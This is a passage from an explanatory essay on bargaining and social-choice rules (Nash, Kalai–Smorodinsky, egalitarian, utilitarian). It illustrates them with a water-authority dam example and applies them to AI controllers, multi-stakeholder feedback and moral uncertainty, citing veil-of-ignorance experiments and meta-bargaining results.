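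The strict version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution keeps monotonicity. But with only P and Q, it would hold party 3 down to 0.5, as it did the rowing club, and if the authority can't do that, there would be no agreement. Among thousands of parties there will almost always be one that every policy satisfies, so the strict version is unusable at that scale. The lexicographic version gives 0.5, 0.5 and 1, but then a party like number 3 may end up worse off when engineers discover something new.

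### Samples and simulated negotiations

No authority will consult a million people about every controller, so authorities will probably use samples. Suppose 1 per cent of the population accepts only Q and everyone else accepts only P. A random sample of 100 people misses the minority entirely about 37 per cent of the time. The Nash solution gives Q the minority's proportion of the sample, which is 0.01 on average and usually between 0 and 0.03. The egalitarian rule gives Q 0 in those 37 per cent of samples and 0.5 in all the others, so a single respondent can change Q's share from 0 to 0.5. A sample of 1,000 would almost always include members of this minority, but any particular person in a population of a million would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of being included.

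Training a model on feedback from many people raises the same issue. A training process that moves towards the Nash solution weights each party by 1 divided by its current utility. Near the solution in this example, someone who accepts P has a weight of about 1 and someone who accepts Q has a weight of 100. The process rarely samples anyone who accepts Q and makes a large correction when it does, so it needs large batches or an average over many steps to become stable.

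Simulations of negotiation are scarcer than simulations of voting. *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026) simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating three numerical settings of a fairness-critical AI system: how much disparity between groups to allow, how heavily to weigh harm, and how much accuracy to give up. The paper compares four protocols over 150 rounds and proposes a hybrid that uses a median to set the scope of the deal and then applies Nash bargaining. The hybrid reached a total satisfaction of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone, and produced an agreement in every round.

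The hybrid's score is a weak reason to prefer it, because the score is the sum of stakeholders' satisfaction, which Nash bargaining doesn't try to maximise. The median probably helps by limiting the influence of extreme positions. Whether that is good depends on whether the people holding them are being unreasonable or are the ones at risk. The paper distinguishes stakeholders' satisfaction with the negotiation from what later happens to the people the system affects. Its parties are simulated, so they aren't evidence of how real ones would behave.

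Another of its results is that a protocol requiring unanimity never reached agreement in any round, even with only 20 parties. This matters here because the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all forbid outcomes that leave anyone below the disagreement point. If the fallback is the present schedule, at least one of thousands of parties may well prefer it to every alternative. These rules would then keep the present schedule unless the authority can compensate that party or chooses a different fallback.

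*On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, by Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin, examines how much a procedure can guarantee each party regardless of what the others do. If the procedure treats all parties and all options alike, and there are at least as many parties as options, the only guarantee that can't be improved on is a lottery that gives every option an equal chance. A procedure could therefore let any party reject the proposed outcome and force that lottery.

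With ninety-nine parties against one, however, this fallback gives everyone a 0.5 chance of getting their preferred option. No alternative is better for both sides, so even the Nash solution stays at the fallback and no longer gives each side a share proportional to its size. The fallback also depends on how the engineers list the options. If they list three near-identical versions of P beside Q, the lone party's chance falls to 0.25. Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin recommend their approach for small committees and direct bargaining, and "emphatically not" for political elections.

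## How could the parties agree on the rule itself?

The fishery and the farms will disagree about the rule for the same reason they disagree about the water. In the dry climate, the fishery does best under the utilitarian rule, followed by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the Nash solution and the egalitarian rule. The farms rank the four rules in the opposite order. If the parties vote or bargain over the rule, they need another rule for that decision, and they will disagree about that one too.

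Perhaps a good rule would select itself. Suppose the parties must choose one of the four rules, or a lottery over them, and they value each rule by the outcome it would give them. The utilitarian rule then selects itself because its outcome has the largest total, and the Nash and egalitarian solutions also select themselves. All three results follow from contraction independence, because the four outcomes form a smaller set of options that still contains each rule's original choice. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks that property. In the smaller set, the farms' best outcome falls from 0.6 to 0.429, and the solution becomes a lottery between the Nash and utilitarian rules that gives the fishery 0.651 and the farms 0.279.

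This test can't settle the dispute, because three rules pass it and they recommend different things. The test is much harder to pass for voting rules that use only rankings. Semih Koray proved in 2000 that such a rule, if it treats all options alike and respects unanimity, can choose itself over every possible set of competitors only if it is a dictatorship.

Two other approaches are meant to end the regress. The parties could adopt the rule people would choose if they didn't know which party they were, or they could use a fixed procedure to settle on a rule from their competing proposals.

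### Choosing without knowing who you are

In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), Harsanyi imagined an impartial observer who judges a society believing she has an equal chance of being anyone in it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk trace what they call his impartial-observer theorem to this paper, published two years before his aggregation theorem. In the dam example, the observer has an even chance of being the fishery or the farms. Release gives her 0.5 on average, Split 0.45 and Store 0.3, so she picks Release. When the number of parties is fixed, the average ranks options in the same order as the sum, so she is a utilitarian.

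The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different answer. People in his "original position" choose the principles for their society's basic institutions behind a veil of ignorance, which hides their wealth, class, talents and interests. Rawls argued that they should choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a decision rule called maximin, rather than rely on probabilities about who they will turn out to be. He called the resulting standard of justice the difference principle. For the dam, this principle gives the egalitarian outcome, 0.429 for each party.

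Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, argued against using maximin as a general rule for making decisions. In his example, you live in New York and must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that you would have to fly to. The worst outcome in New York is a poor job and the worst outcome in Chicago is death in a plane crash, so under maximin you should stay, however small the risk and however much you want the better job. Maximin would also rule out ever crossing a street, because you might be killed.

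Harsanyi objected to the difference principle with the example of a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with the drug. The difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. Rawls defended such results by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource they never owned doesn't use them as a means, and that if it did, the healthy patient could make the same complaint.

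The plane example is less damaging to Rawls than it looks, because he didn't recommend maximin for everyday choices. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, read him as saying that people behind the veil could lose things they need for almost any plan of life, such as rights, opportunities and income. That loss would be so severe that securing these goods also maximises expected utility over a lifetime. But this defence depends on how much people stand to lose, so it doesn't support the difference principle when the worst-off party is a rowing club that wants quiet Sundays.

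Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about the moral standpoint, not about decision theory. Rawls left out probabilities to represent people as autonomous and bound by reciprocity, whereas Harsanyi used equal chances of being each person to express an impersonal standpoint from which everyone's utilities are added up. In the case of ninety-nine parties against one, Harsanyi's observer accepts a 1 per cent risk of being the lone party and adopts P. Someone can reject that choice without misunderstanding probability, by objecting that the ninety-nine parties' gains do nothing for the one who loses.

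A verifier for guaranteed-safe AI also uses maximin, since it reports the lowest probability of success under any of its world models. Harsanyi's complaint applies there too, because a single far-fetched model can reduce every guarantee to 0. Ignoring probabilities is easier to justify for world models, though, because nobody may know how likely each model is, while anyone can count the parties. An authority could therefore take the worst case across climate models but average across people.

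### Between the average and the worst-off

An observer can take a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. She can value each extra unit of utility for a party at level u in proportion to u^(−r), where r measures her aversion to inequality. If one party has half the utility of another, an extra unit for the worse-off party counts 2^r times as much. That is the same amount when r = 0, twice as much when r = 1 and 1,024 times as much when r = 10.

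A curve whose slope at u is u^(−r) is u^(1−r)/(1−r), so she picks the outcome that maximises

u₁^(1−r)/(1−r) + u₂^(1−r)/(1−r) + … + uₙ^(1−r)/(1−r).

With r = 0 this is the plain sum. At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm, whose slope is 1/u, takes its place and gives the Nash solution for a fallback of 0. As r grows without limit, the worst-off party's interests outweigh everyone else's, and she picks the egalitarian outcome. The economist Anthony Atkinson used the same family of curves in 1970 to measure income inequality.

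Between Split and Release, the farms lose 0.8 of a point for each point the fishery gains. The observer stops where the gain and loss balance, which is where the farms' utility divided by the fishery's equals 0.8^(1/r). This ratio is 0.64 at r = 0.5 and 0.8 at r = 1, and 0.8 is the ratio at Split. Going past Split towards Store gains the farms only 0.4 of a point for each point the fishery loses, so she does that only if r is above about 4.1.

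| Aversion to inequality, r | Fishery | Farms | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Utilitarian |
| 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.095 | |
| 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.356 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Nash |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
| 10 | 0.457 | 0.417 | |
| Without limit | 0.429 | 0.429 | Egalitarian |

Most of the change in the outcome happens between r = 0 and r = 0.5, so whether r should be 1 or 4 makes no practical difference at this dam. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution isn't in the family. After the ban on Release, it gave the farms 0.45 and the fishery 0.375, and no value of r would give the farms more than the fishery in that case.

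Harsanyi would say that r must be 0. The parties' utilities come from their choices between lotteries, so they already include any aversion to risk. An observer who might be either party, and who cares only whether her own requirement is met, has a 50 per cent chance of success under Release and 45 per cent under Split. If she picks Split, she accepts a lower chance because the chances are spread more evenly. That choice can be morally reasonable, but it isn't prudent, so the veil alone can't justify it.

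The observer also needs a common scale. To average the two positions, she must decide whether she would rather be the farms at 0.4 or the fishery at 0.5. Not knowing which party she is doesn't help her judge whether a bankrupt farm is worse than a lost generation of fish. Multiplying the farms' utilities by c multiplies their term in the sum by c^(1−r), so they gain by exaggerating their figures if r is below 1 and by understating them if r is above 1. The unit makes no difference only at r = 1, and even then the observer needs an agreed zero for each party. Harsanyi's argument against the difference principle relies on rough comparisons between people, which he thought possible.

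### What people choose behind a veil

Since theory leaves r open, researchers have put people in something like the original position and recorded their choices. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Each group discussed principles for distributing income and tried to agree unanimously on one. The chosen principle determined which distributions could be used to pay the group, and each member then drew an income at random.

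Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose the principle Rawls predicted, making the lowest income as high as possible. Ten chose the one Harsanyi predicted, making the average income as high as possible. Seventy-eight per cent chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Students said they didn't want anyone to starve but wanted to keep the incentive to work. An earlier report on the project, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), found the same preference.

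None of the four rules does this. At the dam, a floor of 0.3 would lead to a lottery between Split and Release that gives the fishery 0.625 and the farms 0.3. A floor of 0.4 would give Split, and no policy or lottery can meet a floor above 0.429 for both parties. The authority could apply such a principle by making the floor a hard constraint and then maximizing total utility. But the parties would then mostly dispute how high the floor should be. Groups agreed far more readily on having a floor than on its height. The North American groups set average floors of $10,000 to $11,000 a year, and the Polish groups nearly $20,000.

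Because these students were playing for about $40, the results may be weak evidence of how people choose when the consequences are severe. Teng and colleagues tested this objection. Their subjects chose how to split money between two players before learning which player they would be. The options ran from 240 for one and nothing for the other to 80 each, and every 20 taken from the richer player gave the poorer one only 10. Everyone then earned more money by moving sliders on a screen to an exact position, which is much easier with a numerical scale. Players saw the scale only if they had received at least a threshold amount from the split.

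With a threshold of 75, which only the equal split met for both players, a clear majority chose the equal split. With a lower threshold, more than a third still did. In two earlier veil experiments without a threshold, only 9 and 13.7 per cent of subjects followed the difference principle. The result supports the reading of Rawls that Teng and colleagues favour, but it is weak evidence against Harsanyi. They calculate that a subject who only wanted the most money on average should also choose 80 each if the scale helped her complete at least three more sliders. Harsanyi had argued that maximin is sensible only where it roughly agrees with maximising expected utility, and this experiment creates such a case.

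Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the idea to AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal quality, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, although in most studies participants believed they were people. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, and some chose before learning which field they would get.

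In the first four studies, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by between 2.2 and 9.3. In the fifth, which labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and described them only with charts, the effect was not statistically significant. After the harvest, participants learned of a new field and chose again. In the second study, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now lose by it, 66 per cent of the veil group chose it again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29 per cent for the veil group and 33 per cent for the others.

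These results are better evidence for the procedure than for any particular rule. Weidinger and colleagues gave their participants only two options and suggest testing a third, the floor principle that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups preferred. Neither set of experiments offered anything like the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

The experiments suggest that r is more than aversion to risk. In the first study by Weidinger and colleagues, participants' attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether they mentioned fairness explained 51.2 per cent. The second figure is probably inflated, since participants gave their reasons afterwards and may have been justifying their choices. But the 1987 students also showed only a weak link between risk and principle, and the bolder students were slightly more favourable to Rawls, the opposite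 of what risk aversion would predict. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) compares each person's choice of an investment with their choice of how to distribute wealth, where both offer the same chances for that person's own wealth. It also finds that people's social preferences are independent of their attitudes to risk. People therefore seem to care about distribution itself, so an r above 0 is a fair description of many of them.

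However, different kinds of impartiality can produce different answers. *Whose impartiality?* (Aguiar, Becker and Miller, 2010) compared people choosing behind a veil of ignorance with two kinds of outside judge, and found striking differences in the distributions they chose. *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (2021) reports survey experiments in which people supported maximin, but for reasons that matched neither Harsanyi's nor Rawls's.

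The fishery's representatives also know whom they represent, and no experiment can make them forget it. The closest practical substitute for forgetting is to agree on a rule for many future systems before anyone knows which disputes it will decide. A regulator for AI controllers in general could do this, because a fishing association may be in the majority in one dispute and the lone objector in another.

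### Bargaining over bargaining rules

Parties who know who they are can still each propose a rule. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, van Damme (1986) studied what happens when two parties propose different rules. Each party's rule implies a demand, which is the utility the rule would give that party. If the rules pick different outcomes, the parties discard every outcome that gives either of them more than its own demand, apply the same two rules to what remains, and repeat. The rationale is that nobody can reasonably claim more than their own rule would give them.

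Suppose the fishery proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives it 0.571, and the farms propose the Nash solution, which gives them 0.4. The parties then discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded. The Nash solution still picks Split, which remains available, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution now gives the fishery only 0.533. Further cuts reduce this to 0.516, then 0.508, approaching 0.5. The fishery ends up at Split and would have done just as well by proposing the Nash solution at the start. If both parties proposed the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the farms would get 0.343, and they could raise this to 0.4 by switching to the Nash solution.

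Two proposals are in equilibrium if neither party can gain by changing only its own. Van Damme proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that is an equilibrium for every bargaining problem. The theorem restricts the parties to rules that are efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, and that satisfy risk sensitivity, a condition on how a party fares when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Scale invariance rules out the utilitarian and egalitarian rules, so a party that believes in either cannot propose it.

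Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removed that limit with a different procedure that allows every bargaining rule and any number of parties and still supports the Nash solution. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that van Damme's procedure can also end inefficiently. In the reservoir example, this happens if the fishery proposes Nash and the farms propose Kalai–Smorodinsky. Their demands of 0.5 and 0.343 are compatible, so both rules select that pair, although Split would give the farms 0.4 without leaving the fishery worse off. Naeve-Steinweg modified the procedure to avoid such defects while keeping van Damme's conclusion.

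The most serious objection is that the answer depends on the procedure. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a similar procedure by Chun so that only the egalitarian rule is an equilibrium in every game. If the fishery and the farms understood both results, the fishery would argue for van Damme's procedure and the farms for the modified one, so the original dispute would return. The theorems are still useful to parties who already accept a particular procedure as fair, perhaps because neither has worked out whom it favours.

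*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) describes a procedure simple enough to judge directly. Suppose the only question is what share of the stored water to release in spring. The fishery wants all of it released and the farms want none. The farms offer a range of shares. The fishery either picks a share from that range or replies with its own range, which must be at least as wide, and the farms must then pick from it. If the farms offered only 0 to 30 per cent, the fishery would reply with 70 to 100 per cent, and the farms' best option would be 70. So the farms offer 0 to 50 per cent, and the fishery picks 50.

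For two parties, this procedure always leads to an egalitarian outcome on a particular common scale, where a policy's utility for a party is the fraction of all policies that the party likes no more than that one. The authority doesn't need to know anyone's preferences, but it does need a way to measure the size of a set of policies. If the policies are settings of a round outlet, measuring by diameter gives a different compromise than measuring by area, as with the method based on preferred directions.

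### Bargaining behind the veil

The game theorist Ken Binmore combined the two approaches in his 1990s work on the social contract. Two people bargain behind the veil, each with an equal chance of ending up in either role. At the dam, their positions are identical, so the Nash solution gives them the highest equal expectations possible. Release gives each person an expected 0.5, which no other policy matches. Nash bargaining behind the veil therefore leads to the utilitarian choice, if someone can hold the loser to the deal.

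Binmore doubted that any outside power could hold a society to an agreement made behind the veil. Without one, whoever turns out to be the farms will refuse the result and ask to go back behind the veil. The only agreement that neither side wants to reopen is the egalitarian outcome, which gives each role a gain of 0.429. Comparing the two gains requires a common scale, and Binmore suggested that societies develop shared standards for such comparisons through cultural evolution.

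For an AI controller, the difference depends on who can reopen its certificate. If the controller will run for decades and nobody can stop it, the certificate is binding and the farms would have to live with Release. If the farms can demand a new review every year, a policy that gives them nothing is unlikely to survive the first review.

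## What has been learned from using the same rules on moral uncertainty?

A person who is unsure which moral theory is correct faces a problem like the water authority's. Philosophers call her situation moral uncertainty, and some treat the theories she finds plausible as members of a group. Each theory ranks her options, as each party at the dam ranks the policies. Her credence in a theory, the probability she gives to its being true, replaces a party's weight. The theories also lack a common scale, because neither utilitarianism nor an absolute ban on killing contains an exchange rate between happiness and broken rules.

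Since these "parties" exist only in a model, philosophers can test a rule on cases with a clear intuitive answer and change whatever produces a bad answer. When they tested the Nash solution this way, much of the trouble came from two inputs that its axioms take as given, the fallback and the list of decisions that the bargain covers.

### Averaging over theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 per cent credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30 per cent credence in a view that counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10 per cent in a view that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The remaining 20 per cent is in a ban on eating pork, which allows either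 the linguine or the curry. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she eats the pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that this is wrong. If she picks the option most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine.

Neither method considers how much is at stake. If only human welfare matters, a worse dinner gives Kira slightly less pleasure, but on the other views the wrong dinner involves needless slaughter or a forbidden act. The most popular method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, does consider the stakes. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is how strong the reasons for choosing it are under that theory. The method multiplies the option's choiceworthiness under each theory by Kira's credence in that theory and adds the results, so it is the utilitarian rule with credences as weights. Newberry and Ord think it would probably lead Kira to choose the curry. MacAskill,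 Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend the method at book length in *Moral Uncertainty*.

The method needs a common scale, and normalising the theories' figures has much the same drawbacks as normalising the parties' utilities. It can also give unlikely theories great influence if their stakes are high enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. For example, if Kira has a tiny credence in the view that killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person, that view could determine most of what she does.

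### A parliament of theories

Nick Bostrom suggested another approach, the parliamentary model, in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Kira imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and she does what they decide. A forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, reprints Bostrom's short summary and describes the model as under-specified.

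Newberry and Ord make the parliamentary model more precise with "proportional chances voting". After negotiating, each delegate votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain, because every vote for an option it hates raises that option's chance of winning. In Kira's parliament of 100, the 60 delegates who oppose the pie would offer concessions to the other 40. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

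A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate rejects. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord let the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins. They can do this because the delegates are imaginary. The parliament's choices can still form a cycle across several decisions, as the three regulators' choices did when they ranked the dam's policies. Putting all of a person's decisions to one vote would solve this, but nobody could compute the result.

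### Nash bargaining with credences as powers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, keep the bargaining between theories but drop the voting. They use the weighted Nash solution, with the person's credence in each theory as its bargaining power. A theory's gain from an option is the option's choiceworthiness under that theory minus the fallback's. The rule doesn't require comparing choiceworthiness between theories, and it gives the same answer if she splits one theory into near-identical versions, because their bargaining powers add up. Following the most likely theory lacks this second property. Under that rule, someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten variants, and 10 per cent in egoism would have to act as an egoist.

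In one example, two theories score three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the fallback is (0, 0). The Nash solution picks the middle option whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7. The credence-weighted sum of the scores does the same, since the middle option always totals 0.7 and each extreme option totals only the credence in the theory that favors it. The rules differ when one theory is much more likely. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum picks the first option, while the Nash solution picks a lottery with a one-in-three chance of the first option and a two-in-three chance of the middle one.

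The Nash solution also seems to support the common practice of splitting donations between causes. Suppose James is unsure whether his money does more good against poverty or for animal welfare, and is inclined to split it. If each extra pound does as much good as the one before, he maximises expected choiceworthiness by giving everything to one cause, unless the two causes tie, in which case he is indifferent. Under the Nash solution, splitting can be the best choice. But a coin toss for the whole sum, weighted by his credences, is then exactly as good as the split, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people like James would be just as happy with the coin toss. The water authority has the same reason to prefer sharing the water every year to settling the matter permanently with one toss.

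### Which fallback?

Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Treutlein faced the same problem in his model of distant agents who cannot communicate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this fallback as a choice, to be judged by whether it gives sensible results. Their candidates include the lowest score each theory gives to any available option, a lottery that picks one theory to decide (the Random Dictator baseline), and doing nothing.

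The lowest available score can change the choice because of an option that nobody wants. In their example, Abdullah must fund one of several applications and is unsure whether animals count morally. He scores the serious applications like this:

| Application | If all species count | If only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to the poor | 10 | 10 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |

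The fallback is the lowest score under each view, which is 10 if all species count and 0 if only humans do. With equal credences, the Nash solution funds the disease project, whose gains of 5 and 9 have a product of 45. Suppose someone then applies for money to inject rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 if all species count and 0 if only humans do. The fallback drops to (−50, 0), and the product of gains becomes 600 for cash transfers and 585 for the disease project, so the money goes to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by taking the lowest scores only from efficient options. A water authority that used the worst available outcomes as its fallback would need the same restriction, or any party could shift the result by proposing a very bad option.

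A team that built a working moral parliament with Nash bargaining found that its results were very sensitive to the fallback. One member gave an example with two worldviews, one that gives equal weight to suffering everywhere and one that gives most weight to what happens nearby.

| Fallback | Gains under A | Gains under B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The status quo | (2, 10) | (4, 6) | 20 | 24 |
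| The worst possible outcome | (10,002, 12) | (10,004, 8) | 120,024 | 80,032 |

When gains are measured from the status quo, B doubles the gain of the worldview that cares about everyone, and B wins. When they are measured from the worst possible outcome, B raises that gain by only 0.02 per cent, and A wins. A feared dam collapse had the same effect on the fishery's share of the water. A can win even without a catastrophe worth 10,000 points. If the local worldview puts the worst outcome 2 points below the status quo, A wins whenever the other worldview puts it more than 2 points below.

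*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) argues, in contrast, that specifying a fallback is not a significant assumption, because scoring it is much like scoring any other action. That is true once everyone agrees which action is the fallback. In the example above, all the scores are consistent with one another, but the result still depends on whether the status quo or the worst outcome counts as zero.

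### Giving each theory a budget

The fallback can also be modelled on a market. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, proposed giving each theory's representative a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* starts from the intuition that someone with credences of 60 and 40 per cent should divide her donations 60 to 40. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) combined this idea with Nash's formula in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. The fallback is the outcome in which each representative spends its share as it likes, and the representatives depart from it only by mutual agreement.

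In one example of a successful trade, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating anyone. Splitting her money equally between fertility treatment and contraception scores 0 under both theories because the effects cancel out. Malaria nets score 3 under both, so the theories' representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

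Such trades may be uncommon. The parliament was first run with the same fallback, and each worldview usually had some option well suited to it, so any departure from separate budgets made at least one worldview worse off. Using a neutral zero instead produced more compromises, but many worldviews would have preferred separate budgets. Separate budgets also suit the dam poorly, because it has only one gate.

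For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead of money. Someone who is 10 per cent sure that she ought to push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers would then push him with probability 0.1. One of the three philosophers finds that plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. As an alternative, they suggest that the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, and that the person then take the option most likely to win it. This may be acceptable for one person's conscience, but a minority at the dam would get nothing because the lottery is never held.

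### One decision or several

Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to work on extinction risk or to homeless people. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give her equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality, which score the combinations as follows, utilitarianism first:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
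| Homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with the worst option as the fallback, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives both theories an average of 0. If she bargains over both choices together, the solution is to let two die and fund work on extinction risk, which gives both theories 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash solution, because any grouping that leaves out some of the decisions in her life seems arbitrary. Expected choiceworthiness gives the same answer whether the choices are made separately or together, if the theories treat the two issues as separable.

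Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the boundary should be drawn around whatever the person can decide now. Nobody can plan a whole life at once, but Jenny can easily compare four combinations. They add that the normalised version of expected choiceworthiness also has a boundary problem.

The same lesson applies to specifications. Suppose the authority runs two dams. One matters greatly to the fish and slightly to the farms, and the other does the reverse. If each dam has only two policies and the parties bargain over each dam separately, the Nash solution picks each dam's policy by coin toss. If they bargain over both dams together, each party gets its preferred policy at the dam it cares about more. A regulator who plans to use the Nash solution should therefore put as many related requirements into one negotiation as the parties can handle, and should fix that list before anyone knows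 which party it favours.

### When an unlikely theory wins

The Nash solution blocks the usual route to fanaticism. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a billion doesn't change the outcome, so a theory can't gain influence by assigning enormous stakes, although fanaticism can still arise through the fallback.

Suppose Kira has 99 per cent credence in a theory that scores P at 1 and Q at 0, and 1 per cent in one that scores them the other way round. If the fallback scores 0 under both theories, the Nash solution picks P with probability 0.99. If the likely theory instead scores the fallback at −49, the probability of P falls to 0.5, and at −99 or lower the solution picks Q for certain. This happens because the likely theory then rates either option as a large improvement on the fallback, so choosing Q over P gives up only a small percentage of the gain. The case follows from a general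 condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive. They leave open whether fanaticism is always a fault, and judge the Nash solution somewhat more resistant to it than expected choiceworthiness.

The arithmetic is the same for ninety-nine parties against one. If the fallback were a dangerous AI system that the ninety-nine feared and the lone party didn't mind, the Nash solution could give the lone party everything it wanted. This is a strong reason not to use a disaster as the fallback, even when a disaster is an accurate forecast of what would happen without a deal.

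In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, mainly because of the boundary problem and how bargaining treats lotteries. In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they found bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

### AI agents with several theories

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) trains agents on trolley problems in which moral theories vote on what the agent does. In one problem, the agent can push a large man onto the track, switch the trolley to another track, or do nothing. Under Nash voting, which is a different method from the Nash bargaining solution, the agent almost never chose the compromise of switching. Instead, it did what the theory with slightly more credence favoured. Under variance voting, which normalises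 the theories' scores, the agent switched as long as the credences were fairly close.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats the problem formally as one of social welfare and proposes methods that resist fanaticism. *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets the credences depend on the situation and the action, so an agent can give a theory less weight when assessing one action than another. Credences must add up to 1, so lowering one may mean raising another even though the context gives no reason to. Adjusting the parties' weights at a dam would have a similar effect, because only the ratios between the weights matter.

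### Theories and people

At most one of Kira's conflicting theories is true, and ignoring a false theory wrongs nobody. But a fishery that loses its water suffers a loss whatever probabilities anyone assigns. This difference reverses the case for scale invariance, which is a protection when the enormous stakes belong to a theory that is almost certainly wrong. In the kindergarten example, where the choice was between one child's certain death and the other children losing a toy, the same property made the Nash solution favour saving the toys. The argument from fanaticism applies to people only where there is reason to doubt the stakes they report.

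Unlike Kira's theories, people can refuse a deal. The fallback for theories is a modelling choice, but the fishery and the farms will do something if the talks fail, and the authority can investigate what. It must then decide whether that fallback is fair, since a party may have made it worse on purpose to strengthen its position. Treutlein shows that fallbacks chosen as threats can lead to a bargain worse than the outcome of everyone pursuing their own interests. He also shows that a subgroup can sometimes do better by abandoning the Nash solution and cooperating only among its members.

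Misreporting is the remaining difference. Newberry and Ord can stipulate that delegates are honest and believe in a lottery that will never take place. An authority could deceive the fishery this way at most once, so it must either run a real lottery or lose the incentive to compromise that the lottery creates.

*Moral uncertainty and public justification* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2024) considers moral uncertainty together with public reason liberalism, the view that political decisions need a justification that people who disagree can accept. Merging specifications requires such a justification. Even if a policy has the highest expected choiceworthiness by the water authority's credences, the farms could reasonably ask why those credences should decide what happens to their water.

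## Which outcomes do people accept as fair?

The farms are more likely to keep to a water agreement if they think it is fair. Researchers have used two methods to test what people regard as fair. Some let pairs of people bargain over real money and record the deals. Others describe a division between strangers and ask people with nothing at stake which outcome is just. Only the second method tests views of fairness directly, because bargainers may accept a deal out of fear of ending up with less rather than because they think it is fair.

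### Rescaled prizes in the laboratory

In the 1970s, Nydegger and Owen tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs of people. The pairs respected symmetry and contraction independence but consistently violated scale invariance, perhaps because they compared what each person would get. Roth and Malouf (1979) and Roth and Murnighan (1982) also found that bargainers tended towards equal money payoffs. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports that this tendency seems to depend on whether bargainers know each other's payoffs as well as their own.

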